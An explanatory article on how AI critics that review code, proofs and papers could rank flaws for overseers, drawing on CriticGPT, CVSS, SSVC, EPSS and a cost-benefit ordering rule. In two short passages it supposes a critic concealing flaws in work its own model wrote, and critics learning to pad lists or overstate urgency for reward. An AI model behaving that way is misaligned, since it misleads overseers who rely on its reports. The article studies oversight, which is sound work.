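# Teaching AI Critics to Rank Flaws by Importance

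## What an AI critic does and what severity means

An AI critic is a model that writes comments on the flaws in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof or a draft paper. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, reads the comments and then accepts the work, sends it back or sets the comments aside. Overseers have limited time, so the order of the comments matters. A critic that ranks its comments has to judge severity, meaning how much harm a flaw would do if nobody fixed it.

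### Why overseers use critics

Developers train most chat models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) points out that this works because judging an answer is usually quicker and easier than writing a good one. The paper expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess models' output reliably. If raters keep missing the same kind of error, they reward answers that contain it, and training will push the model towards making it.

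Researchers call the search for remedies "scalable oversight", and critics are one of the simpler remedies. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that a critic find the actual problem, which matters for ranking. Most experiments have tested only whether a judge with AI help correctly decides if a solution is flawed. But a judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason, and that kind of success may not carry over to harder problems. The paper therefore collects flawed solutions in fields from surgery to contract law, with expert notes on the errors that researchers can compare with a critic's findings.

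In software companies, the pressure comes from volume as much as difficulty. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which a colleague traditionally reads before the changes are added to the code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read properly. It now runs an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request. Anthropic says the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that share doesn't measure how many comments were right or worth the reader's time. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, also uses an AI reviewer on every internal pull request.

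Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product that already ranks the flaws it finds. Several AI agents read a code change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks these problems against what the code does and filters out the false ones. The system removes duplicates, orders the remaining problems by severity and attaches each comment to the line it concerns.

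Critics are also used outside code review. Security auditors use them to search existing programs for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and researchers use them to catch errors in the proofs or statistics of draft papers. Critics also help train other models, since raters can give better ratings when they have a critic's comments.

### One function and five comments

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic, CriticGPT, with a short programming task. The task is to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer converts the path into a full path, then uses startswith() to check that it begins with the characters "/safedir".

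The check compares characters, not folders. A folder called "/safedir_private" lies outside the safe directory, yet its name begins with the same eight characters, so the function hands over its files. Symbolic links, which are files that point to another place on the disk, offer another way out: a link inside "/safedir" can lead elsewhere, and the function looks only at the path of the link itself. CriticGPT's comment named both routes and recommended commonpath(), which compares whole folder names, or something more robust. (commonpath() alone would stop the look-alike folder and do nothing about links, so even a correct comment can come with an incomplete repair.)

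Suppose the critic had made four more comments on the same function. The table lists all five in the order they would appear beside the code and shows where each might rank.

| Place in the list | Comment | What it is | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The function's name, get_file_object, is vague | Nitpick | 4 |
| 2 | The function has no docstring (a short description of its purpose) | Nitpick | 3 |
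| 3 | abspath() leaves ".." in a path, so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" gets through | False finding | 2 |
| 4 | "/safedir" is already a full path, so converting it is redundant | Nitpick | 5 |
| 5 | startswith() lets users escape the safe directory | Serious flaw | 1 |

Each comment is a finding, a claim that a flaw exists. A nitpick is a true but trivial finding. A false finding claims a flaw that does not exist; other writers call it a false positive or a hallucinated problem. The third comment is false because abspath(), the Python function that produces the full path, does remove "..". It turns the example into "/etc/passwd", which fails the check. The claim still sounds expert, and an overseer who does not know Python well would have to test it.

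Precision is the share of findings that are true. Four of the five are, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic found, so calculating it requires knowing how many flaws the critic missed. Suppose the critic missed two: the function looks for a relative path such as "notes.txt" in whatever folder the program is running from, and it raises an error type that nobody has defined. The critic then found four of six real flaws, so recall is 4/6, or about 67%.

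Nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real program, so researchers often plant known bugs and count how many a critic catches.

Neither precision nor recall accounts for importance. If one critic reports only the three nitpicks and another reports only the startswith() problem, both have a precision of 100%. But the nitpicking critic has a recall of 3/6, or 50%, while the critic that found the security hole has a recall of 1/6, or 17%, so the worse critic scores higher. Weighting the flaws would fix this. If the security hole counts for 100 and each of the other five flaws for 1, the nitpicking critic's recall becomes 3/105, about 3%, and the other critic's becomes 100/105, about 95%. But someone has to choose the weights, which requires judging how severe each flaw is.

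McAleese and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they designed their rating forms. They ask which is better, a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, or one that raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. They had raters score the features separately: whether the critique left out any clear and severe issue, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs, and how helpful it was overall. They note that the scores for completeness and for catching the known bug behave like recall. Longer critiques tend to score higher on both, but they also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs.

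Developers can move a critic along the trade-off between precision and recall by changing its instructions. The talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes asking GPT-5 for every possible issue in a code change, which gives high recall but much lower precision. Asking only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix gives high precision but much lower recall.

### Four meanings of importance

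When a reviewer calls a flaw "important", they may mean that it would do serious harm, that the harm is likely, that they are confident the flaw exists, or that it needs fixing soon. People often treat these as the same thing, but they differ in the file-access function.

The harm depends on what an escape exposes. It is large if "/safedir_private" holds medical records and small if it holds old holiday photographs. The likelihood of an escape depends instead on who chooses the paths. On a public website, strangers choose them, and some will try to break out. In a script that one person runs at home, the same hole exposes the same records, but probably nobody will ever use it.

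Confidence is how sure the critic is that a finding is true, which is separate from how severe the flaw would be. The false comment about ".." describes a worse harm than the true comment about look-alike folders, because such a flaw would expose every file the program can read. A critic that ranked findings by described harm alone could well put the false one first. It is second in the table only on the assumption that the critic was less sure of it. One test run would show that the comment is false, and Anthropic's reviewer has a verification step for such cases.

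Urgency depends on how soon the work will be used. The security hole needs closing tonight if the function is already running on a public server, but it can wait if the code is a draft that nobody will use until next month. Minor flaws can also be urgent, such as a misspelt name in a letter that goes to the printer in an hour.

Distinguishing the four is useful because each calls for a different response from the overseer. An overseer might respond to low confidence by running a test first, and to high urgency by interrupting someone. If the critic only labels a flaw "high", the overseer has to guess which of the four the label refers to.

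### How CVSS scores severity

Software security has had a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), since 2004. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns it. In version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, called the "base metrics", and each answer has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
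|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away an attack can come | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something first | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
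| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other systems | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The analyst writes the answers as a line of abbreviations called a vector. Suppose the file-access function runs on a public website, needs no login and exposes files that would do serious damage if they leaked, but doesn't let anyone change them. Its vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which describes an easy attack over the network that needs no privileges and no help from another person. It ends with S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N, which describes serious damage that stays within one system and consists entirely of leaked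 information. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) lists the same vector for a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a simple request.

A fixed formula turns the vector into a number. When Scope is Unchanged it runs as follows:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

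A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. When Scope is Changed, the impact equation changes, the weights for attacks that need Low or High privileges rise, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 before the ceiling applies.

For the file-access function, Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum, 7.48, rounds up to 7.5, which makes the function's flaw High on FIRST's five-level scale: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

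A single answer can change the severity level. If the exposed files matter little, Confidentiality drops to Low and the score drops to 5.3. If the attacker instead needs an ordinary user account, the score is 6.5. Both scores are Medium. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) found in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that professional users do not always give the same answers.

The decimals make the scores look more exact than they are. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws into levels by judgement, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced that sorting. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination of answers that the experts regarded as High can score from 6.6 to 9.3. The score therefore approximates expert opinion and was not derived from records of the damage that flaws had caused.

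The base score mainly covers harm, one of the four meanings of importance. It also covers how easy an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, FIRST tells analysts to assume that configuration if it is reasonable. For example, an analyst would assume that a folder like "/safedir_private" exists, even if most servers don't have one.

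Version 3.1 handles the other three meanings through optional "temporal" metrics, which multiply the base score. Exploit Code Maturity represents the likelihood of attack, Report Confidence how certain it is that the flaw exists, and Remediation Level urgency, which falls once an official fix is out. Even at their lowest values of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.95, the three multipliers together reduce the score by only about a fifth. A 7.5 with the lowest level of confidence becomes 6.9, and if the attack is also purely theoretical and an official patch exists, it becomes 6.0. An AI critic that used these weights would barely lower the score of a doubtful finding.

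FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023. It splits Attack Complexity in two, separating the defences an attacker must defeat from the circumstances that must happen to be present, and it replaces Scope with separate ratings for damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems. It also drops Report Confidence, Remediation Level and the scoring formula. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the working group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was more severe, and ranked the sets with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their game results. Five members of the group then marked where they thought each severity level should begin, and the group averaged their answers. Suppliers can still add an optional note on urgency, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023)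 specifies that it has no effect on the score.

FIRST insists in the guides to both versions that the base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Risk also depends on who is attacking and on what the affected system does for its owner. Users have often ignored this warning, and some rules leave them little choice. FIRST itself cites the payment card security standard, which requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more.

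The difference between severity and risk matters more as the number of flaws grows. The public catalogue of software flaws gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams cannot decide what to repair first from severity scores alone. They also need to know which flaws attackers are exploiting, which of their own machines are exposed and what a breach would cost the business. The scores themselves have also become less uniform. The US standards agency NIST used to analyse catalogue entries centrally but now reserves full analysis for priority cases, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). For the rest, users rely mainly on the score from whoever issued the entry, which may be the company that sells the flawed product.

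## Three views on what a critic should report

Anyone building an AI critic has to decide how it should handle minor and doubtful findings. Some people want it to report everything and leave the sorting until later, so that no real flaw gets lost. Others want it to rank its findings on a shared scale. A group at Carnegie Mellon University would rather judge each flaw by what the reader would do about it. Much of this debate concerns security reports and the people who sort them, but an overseer with a long list of AI comments faces the same problem.

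### Report everything and filter later

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report security flaws. Staff then triage the reports, deciding which to check, in what order, and which to drop. In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026) describes a principle behind the triage queues he helped build at Bugcrowd, which runs such programmes. The principle was that staff should never dismiss a report of a real vulnerability (a false negative). Every plausible report therefore got the benefit of the doubt, and a skilled person spent time trying to disprove it.

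Ellis still thinks the principle is right, because dismissing a true report does much more harm than checking a false one, which takes about an hour. When a true report is dismissed, the flaw stays in place and the researcher who sent it learns that the queue isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it.

Some invented numbers show how far this reasoning goes. Suppose a check takes one hour and a missed flaw would cost 200 hours of repair work. On average, checking then pays for any finding with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being true, so the critic should pass on findings that it thinks are almost certainly false. (This assumes that somebody has the hour to spare, which becomes less likely as the list grows.)

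CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, follows a similar rule. In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) advise its analysts to presume that a report is credible and then look for reasons to disqualify it. They accept some extra work on bad reports to avoid rejecting good ones. Reasons to doubt a report include raw output from a testing tool and a missing attack scenario. They considered adding poor grammar but decided against it because many reporters write in a second language. They also treat whether a flaw exists separately from how much harm it would do. A reporter who exaggerates the harm deserves more suspicion but may still have found a real flaw.

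Severity is often unclear until someone investigates. Spring and colleagues had analysts rate an insulin pump flaw for a fictional hospital. The flaw lets an attacker record the pump's wireless commands and replay them. A badly wrong dose can kill a patient within hours, so the rating depended on whether the hospital would notice the problem in time. The scenario didn't include this information, which Spring and colleagues think is probably why the analysts disagreed. A critic that reads only the pump's code lacks the same information, and if it leaves out flaws it guesses are minor, nobody will have the chance to supply it.

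Small flaws can also combine into a serious one, which security analysts call chaining. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) describes a product with two flaws. One lets an attacker run programs on the product, but only from inside the victim's network. The other only leaks information, but an attacker can exploit it from anywhere. An attacker can use the leak to get into the network and then take over the product. The file-access function from the previous section could be part of a similar chain. A symbolic link gets past its check only if someone can place a link inside "/safedir". Suppose another part of the website unpacks archives that visitors upload and keeps any links it finds in them. A critic reviewing that part alone might reasonably call keeping the links a nitpick, even though it could give an attacker a way to place the link.

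Some people also worry that a critic is harder to trust if it leaves out flaws. When a critic doesn't mention a flaw, the overseer cannot tell whether the flaw doesn't exist, the critic misjudged it or the critic concealed it. This matters most when the critic might favour the work, for instance because the same model wrote it. If the critic instead lists the flaw last with a low rating, an auditor can later compare the rating with what went wrong. People with this worry can accept a ranking as long as it includes every flaw the critic found.

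Some researchers have given AI reviewers a similar rule. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on code changes that each contain a known bug. One reviewer works in two passes. In the first, the model may report only problems it is confident are real bugs. In the second, it rereads the code alongside its own list, mainly to look for bugs it missed, and removes only obvious false findings. The instructions for this pass include "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." The second pass raised detection for all four models tested, but it combined a second look at the code with a lower bar for reporting, so the rule about doubtful issues may not explain the improvement.

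*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a single pass loses real flaws. It contains 1,000 code changes, half of which have problems that human reviewers had raised. One model reviewed the same changes five times and found only 27 of these problems every time. The researchers then had a model merge ten reports on each change and discard the mistakes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised recall from 14% to 30%. The published scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so collecting more findings and filtering them afterwards did not make the final list less accurate. The list was still poor, since roughly five in six comments matched nothing the human reviewers had raised.

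Ellis accepts that the principle works only while plausible but wrong reports are rare. AI has made such reports almost effortless to write, and he thinks that queues designed never to miss anything are being overwhelmed. He still regards limits on who may submit as a temporary measure at best. He would rather repair the triage process, because anyone who has found a vulnerability has found a risk that somebody needs to hear about.

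### Rank on a common severity scale

People who favour ranking start from the overseer's limited time. An overseer who can check only ten findings today will check some ten whether or not the critic ranks them. An unranked list still has an order, often the order of the lines in the file, and a tired reader will probably check the top more carefully. In the five-comment example in the previous section, that order put the vague function name first and the security hole last.

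A critic that copied human code reviewers might produce many minor comments. When Zeng and colleagues first collected the changes that reviewers had asked for, fewer than 15% concerned how the software behaved. The rest were about things like names, layout, documentation and structure. A critic that raised problems in the same proportions would make at least five or six other comments for each functional defect it reported.

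Zeng and colleagues therefore advise developers of review tools to separate feedback by severity, presenting functional defects as mandatory repairs and everything else as optional suggestions. They recommend this partly because reviewers disagree about which optional improvements are necessary, and partly because the tools are better at finding functional defects. The tool they studied most closely found 55% of the logic problems that reviewers raised but only 4% of the layout problems.

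They are sorting by type of problem, which is only a rough guide to severity. A wrong message in a window that nobody opens is a functional defect, but it matters less than a confusing structure that can cause bugs for years. Still, a reviewer can usually tell the two types apart without knowing who uses the software, and even this sorting would put the security hole in the file-access function at the top.

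A common scale also lets people compare findings from different sources. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* traces CVSS to hardware and software vendors who were responding to a need for a uniform severity rating. Without one, an organisation with products from fifty suppliers would receive warnings in each supplier's own terms and could not tell whether one supplier's "important" is worse than another's "serious". FIRST intends the score not to depend on who assigns it, and its specification, as quoted by Wunder and colleagues, calls scoring "agnostic to the individual and their organization".

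The prompts in CR-Bench-v2 show how easily severity labels can come to mean different things without a shared scale. The two-pass reviewer's instructions place data corruption under "medium", while the instructions that Pereira and colleagues used to label the known bugs place data loss under "critical". The one-pass reviewer has to choose between "high", "medium" and "low" with no definitions. Merging these lists by label could put two very similar bugs two levels apart. A company that runs several AI reviewers would want to merge their lists, though the researchers did not.

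A shared scale can still account for local circumstances. Under FIRST's specification for CVSS 4.0, the score starts from the worst assumptions about the threat and the affected organisation. The supplier does this general analysis once, and each customer can then replace the assumptions with what they know about current attacks and their own systems. A customer who knows nothing more is left with a score that is too high rather than too low, which partly answers the worry about dismissing flaws before anyone has investigated them.

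Labels also let readers choose where to stop. A critic that silently drops minor findings makes that choice for everyone. With labels, a hospital can read the whole list while a hobbyist reads only the items marked Critical, and either can change their mind later. The payment card industry sets such a threshold with its rule against flaws scoring 4.0 or more. Spring and colleagues, who criticize CVSS, note that Red Hat and Microsoft also adapt the scale. The two companies convert its scores into severity levels in different ways, but both give extra weight to whether an attack needs a user's help.

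Advocates of a common scale can also point out that ratings don't have to be exact to be useful. If most of the serious flaws rank above most of the nitpicks, the overseer's first hour goes to more important problems than it would with an unsorted list. Confusing a 6.9 with a 7.1 does little damage unless a rule treats the two scores differently. Professional users seem to agree. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 of them, and 85% found CVSS inconsistent, yet 80% still considered it useful. An assessment took them about five minutes on average, much less than the hour that Ellis allows for checking a false report.

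### Judge a flaw by the decision it would change

Art Manion, who led the vulnerability analysis team at Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC, had contributed to CVSS and belonged to the FIRST group that maintains it, according to his slides for *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). In December 2018 he and his colleagues published *Towards Improving CVSS*. They complained that too many organisations treat base scores as measures of risk despite FIRST's warning, as reported in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. They also objected that nobody had justified the scoring formula, either in theory or from data. Wunder and colleagues say the group's later paper, *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), criticises CVSS for failing to account for context or for consequences to human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

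The alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, which Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed in the first version of *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. Its central idea is that people who manage vulnerabilities need decisions, which a severity score does not provide. The second version uses the analogy of a child's fever, where a reading of 40.5°C is useful because parents know it means going to hospital at once. CVSS provides the reading but little advice on what to do about it.

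The half-point margin of error makes the score harder to act on. Spring and colleagues calculate that, if the errors follow a normal distribution, a score of 8.9 is "really 60% high and 40% critical". An organisation that repairs Critical flaws tonight and High flaws next month would often be choosing between those dates because of scoring error.

Spring and colleagues set six requirements for a better method. Its results should be decisions, it should allow for different groups of users, and both its inputs and its outputs should be categories rather than numbers. It should also be transparent and explainable. By their own assessment, decision trees meet all six requirements and CVSS version 3.0 meets one. (They chose the requirements as well as the method, so the result is not surprising.)

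SSVC has separate trees for the suppliers who write repairs, the "deployers" who install them and the coordinators who pass on reports. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* contains the current version for deployers, which asks four questions:

- Exploitation: are attackers already using the flaw (Active), is there a published or well-known method of attack (Public PoC, for "proof of concept"), or neither (None)?
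- System Exposure: is the system on the open internet (Open), on a network with some restrictions (Controlled), or local or tightly restricted (Small)?
- Automatable: can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to breaking in?
- Human Impact: how badly would an attack affect people's safety and the organisation's essential work, from Low to Very High?

The answers lead to one of four priorities. Defer means doing nothing for now, and Scheduled means waiting for regular maintenance. Out-of-cycle means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. Immediate means putting all resources into the repair, even if normal operations have to stop.

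Suppose the file-access function belongs to a package that many organisations install, and a clinic uses it on a public website, next to a folder of patient records whose name differs on every server. Nobody has reported an attack, but escaping from a folder with a crafted path is a well-known method, so Exploitation is Public PoC. Exposure is Open because the site is on the internet. Automatable is No because an attacker has to investigate each server by hand to find the folder's name. A leak would distress patients, but the clinic could still treat them, so its analyst rates Human Impact as Medium. These answers lead to Scheduled, so the clinic installs the fix during its next regular maintenance.

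The table shows how the same flaw fares elsewhere, and at the clinic once attacks begin.

| Situation | Exploitation | Exposure | Automatable | Human Impact | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script on one person's computer, next to holiday photographs | Public PoC | Small | No | Low | Defer |
| The clinic's website | Public PoC | Open | No | Medium | Scheduled |
| The clinic's website, after reliable reports of attacks | Active | Open | No | Medium | Out-of-cycle |
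| A hospital website under attack, where the folder holds passwords that could shut the hospital down | Active | Open | No | Very High | Immediate |

These users would all see the same CVSS base score, 7.5, because it describes qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and between users. They could adjust the score for their own circumstances, but this is optional, and Spring and colleagues observe that base scores are by far the most commonly used. SSVC instead requires users to answer the questions about context before they can reach a priority.

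Of the 72 combinations of answers in the deployer's table, only 3 lead to Immediate, the top priority, and all 3 involve active attacks on a system that is open to the internet. Another 20 lead to Out-of-cycle, 42 to Scheduled and 7 to Defer. The table doesn't rank flaws that have the same priority, so an overseer with fifty Scheduled findings still has to decide where to begin.

Organisations can change the table to suit how much risk they will accept. In CERT/CC's example, one team repairs a flaw on schedule, another repairs the same flaw out of cycle, and both decisions are legitimate. CISA has its own tree for US government bodies and critical infrastructure, with priorities that indicate who needs to get involved. "Attend" requires supervisors, and "Act", the highest priority, also requires the organisation's leaders.

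SSVC's question about exploitation concerns the present, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model relied partly on private attack-alert data from the company Kenna Security in 2021. The estimate is useful because attackers never exploit most catalogued flaws. Suppose one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.2% chance of exploitation, while another scores 7.5 and has a 40% chance. Ranking by severity puts the first flaw on top, although attackers are 200 times as likely to exploit the second. Spring and colleagues suggest that a high enough EPSS estimate could count as Active in SSVC even before anyone observes an attack, which would move the clinic's repair from Scheduled to Out-of-cycle. But they criticise EPSS for using private data and a model whose estimates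 cannot be explained in terms people can follow. EPSS also covers only flaws in the public catalogue, so a critic reviewing unpublished code would have no estimate to use.

An AI critic built on this approach would start from the overseer's options. A journal editor, for example, can accept a paper, ask for changes or reject it. A statistical error that reverses the main result affects that choice, while a misspelt name usually doesn't. The importance of a flaw also depends partly on what else the critic has found. If one error is already enough to reject the paper, a second fatal error doesn't change the editor's decision. A critic that followed this approach too literally would leave out the second error, even though the author would want to know about it.

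The critic would also need information that the work rarely contains, such as where a program will run and who depends on it. If no one supplies these facts, the critic has to guess them. Spring and colleagues described their trees as hypotheses that need testing before anyone treats them as fit for use.

### Where the views part

A single system can use parts of all three approaches. Anthropic's code reviewer already combines a wide search with a ranking by severity, and a developer could add SSVC's questions at the end. The disagreement is about what the overseer should see and how far to trust the ranking. It depends on four questions that evidence could help to answer.

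One question is whether long lists of flaws do harm. If overseers can skim a long list and still notice the serious flaw, reporting everything does little harm. But if they stop reading halfway, they will miss any flaw near the bottom. False findings also take time to check, even when the overseer finds the serious flaw. Pereira and colleagues mention feedback from engineers that noisy comments reduce productivity and slow the adoption of AI reviewers.

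It is also unclear whether anyone can judge severity reliably. A common scale is much less useful if two raters give the same flaw different scores. SSVC breaks the judgement into smaller questions, but people can disagree about those too. Its developers dropped a question about the value of a supplier's product after six analysts in a pilot study agreed little on the answers. CISA's version does not allow "unknown" as an answer, so analysts choose the most reasonable assumption, and the resulting priority does not show their doubt. Reporting every flaw postpones the problem, since somebody still has to filter the list, though they may know more by then.

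Even if experts agree about severity, developers may not be able to train a model to judge it. They could train a critic on people's severity ratings, or they could reward it when its comments lead to better work. The second approach is closer to the idea behind SSVC. Spring and colleagues would probably not want a neural network to set the final priority, because they judge that neural networks meet none of the six requirements. As a possible compromise, the critic could answer the separate questions, with reasons, and a fixed table could turn the answers into a priority. The overseer could then dispute a single answer, such as whether the system is open to the internet.

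The last question is whether incentives distort the judgement. Reporters have a reason to exaggerate if a programme pays more for severe flaws, while a supplier that scores flaws in its own product has a reason to understate them. Removing the ratings would not solve the problem, because people also send in many weak reports in the hope that one will be paid. AI critics could learn similar habits in training. A critic rewarded for the number of true flaws it finds might pad its list with nitpicks, and one rewarded for changing the overseer's decision might learn to make every flaw sound urgent.

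## How to order flaws when the reader has limited time

An overseer who cannot check every finding needs a rule for choosing the order. A simple one uses three numbers for each finding:

- p, the probability that the flaw is real
- L, the loss if the flaw is real and nobody fixes it
- c, the time a check takes

The overseer should check findings in order of p × L / c, starting with the highest, where p is the probability that the flaw is real, L is its severity, and c is the time needed to check it. A critic that ranks by severity alone ignores p and c.

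### Where the rule comes from

Suppose that a check always settles whether a flaw is real, that fixing a real flaw takes almost no effort, and that no finding affects the value of checking another. Checking a false finding then saves nothing, and checking a true one saves L. If a finding has probability p of being true and takes c minutes to check, checking it saves p × L on average, or p × L / c per minute. Because the overseer's time is limited, they should first check the findings that save the most per minute.

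The same order is best if the overseer will eventually check everything but real flaws do damage in the meantime. L is then the damage per minute of delay. If findings X and Y are next to each other in the list, checking X first delays Y by c(X) minutes, which adds expected damage of p(Y) × L(Y) × c(X). Checking Y first adds p(X) × L(X) × c(Y). X should go first if delaying Y does less damage than delaying X, which is equivalent to p(X) × L(X) / c(X) > p(Y) × L(Y) / c(Y). Swapping two neighbours doesn't change how long any other finding waits, so the overseer can repeat the comparison until the whole list is in order. Mathematicians found the same rule in the 1950s for scheduling jobs and for searching boxes for a hidden object.

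The argument for checking every plausible report used the same quantities, but only to decide whether a finding is worth an hour of checking. It doesn't show which finding to check first when fifty are worth an hour each.

The rule includes three of the four meanings of importance. Confidence is p, and L combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The rule leaves out the fourth, urgency, so the overseer should check an urgent finding first, even if other findings have higher ratios, as long as those can wait without much damage.

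### An hour and twelve findings

Suppose a critic reports twelve findings on a program and the overseer has 60 minutes. The numbers are invented, and L is measured in hours of later repair work.

| Finding | p | L (hours) | c (minutes) | p × L | p × L / c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a rare timing error may corrupt saved records | 0.3 | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| B: ten nitpicks (figures for each) | 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
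| C: the nightly backup skips a folder | 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 36 | 1.20 |

The next table shows what the overseer gets through under three different orders.

| Order | Checks completed in 60 minutes | Expected saving (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| By confidence, p | All ten nitpicks | 9.5 |
| By severity, L | A | 30 |
| By p × L / c | C and six nitpicks | 41.7 |

An overseer who orders by confidence uses 50 minutes on nitpicks and has too little time left for C. One who orders by severity uses the whole hour on A, which has a 70% chance of being false. Under the full rule, C comes first. A has the next highest ratio but doesn't fit into the remaining half hour, so the overseer moves on to the nitpicks.

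The estimates don't have to be exact. C stays ahead of A unless its true probability is below 0.375, so the critic could overstate its confidence in C by a factor of two without changing the order.

Checking time makes no difference here, because C also has the highest p × L. If A had a probability of 0.4, its p × L would be 40, and an overseer who ignored checking time would start with A. That would save 40 hours on average, slightly less than the 41.7 hours saved by checking C and six nitpicks.

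At a probability of 0.5, A's ratio is 0.83, still below C's, so the rule still saves 41.7 hours, but checking A alone would save 50. The rule falls short here because half a check is worth nothing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that choosing the best set of indivisible checks for a fixed budget is a "knapsack problem", named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. Sorting by ratio usually comes close to the best choice, and the error shrinks when each check takes only a small part of the available time. A computer could solve the exact problem for twelve findings, but it would need to know in advance how long the overseer will spend.

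### When the assumptions fail

Many checks are inconclusive. An overseer may fail to reproduce a real timing error, for example. If a check reveals a real flaw with probability q, the expected saving falls to p × q × L. An unsuccessful check lowers p without bringing it to zero. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.6, one unsuccessful check reduces p to about 0.29. A second attempt would then be worth a little over half as much as the first, so the overseer should usually try other findings before returning to this one.

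The option to stop early complicates the ordering further. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* analyses a search for one object hidden among several boxes, where each search has a cost and the reward depends on the box. If all the rewards are equal, the best strategy is always either to search the box with the highest chance of success per unit of cost or to stop, but if the rewards differ, the best strategy may never search that box. Similarly, a nitpick may not be worth checking even if an overseer can confirm it in seconds.

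Fixes also take time. If repairing a flaw takes f hours, confirming it saves at most L − f, and nothing if f is larger than L. The time for repairs may also come out of the same hour as the checks. If fixing the backup takes the overseer another 60 minutes, finding C takes 30 minutes to check and, on average, 54 to repair. Its ratio then falls from 1.20 to 0.43, which is below A's if A is quick to fix.

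Park and colleagues tested whether it helps to include ease of repair in a ranking. They used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, and let a simulated reviewer check 144. One ranking used only the estimated risk that an answer was wrong. The other multiplied this risk by the severity of the error and by how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. Nearly all the answers chosen by each ranking were wrong, but about 102 of those chosen by the second were repairable, compared with 43 for risk alone. The share of wrong answers left uncorrected therefore fell from 88% to 72%.

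This meant giving severe errors lower priority. Park and colleagues rated a wrong conclusion as three times as severe as a wrong number but only a fifth as easy to repair, so the wrong number ranks higher at equal risk. When they weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, the second ranking left more harm in place than ranking by risk did. The gain in repairs was also partly a result of the test's design, since the type of planted error influenced both the ranking and whether a repair counted as possible. The main test assumed that every check took the same effort, so it provides little evidence about c.

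For many overseers, a flaw that nobody can repair is still worth finding. A journal editor, for example, can reject a paper after learning that its central proof fails. A critic should rank a flaw lower for being hard to repair only if the overseer has no other useful response.

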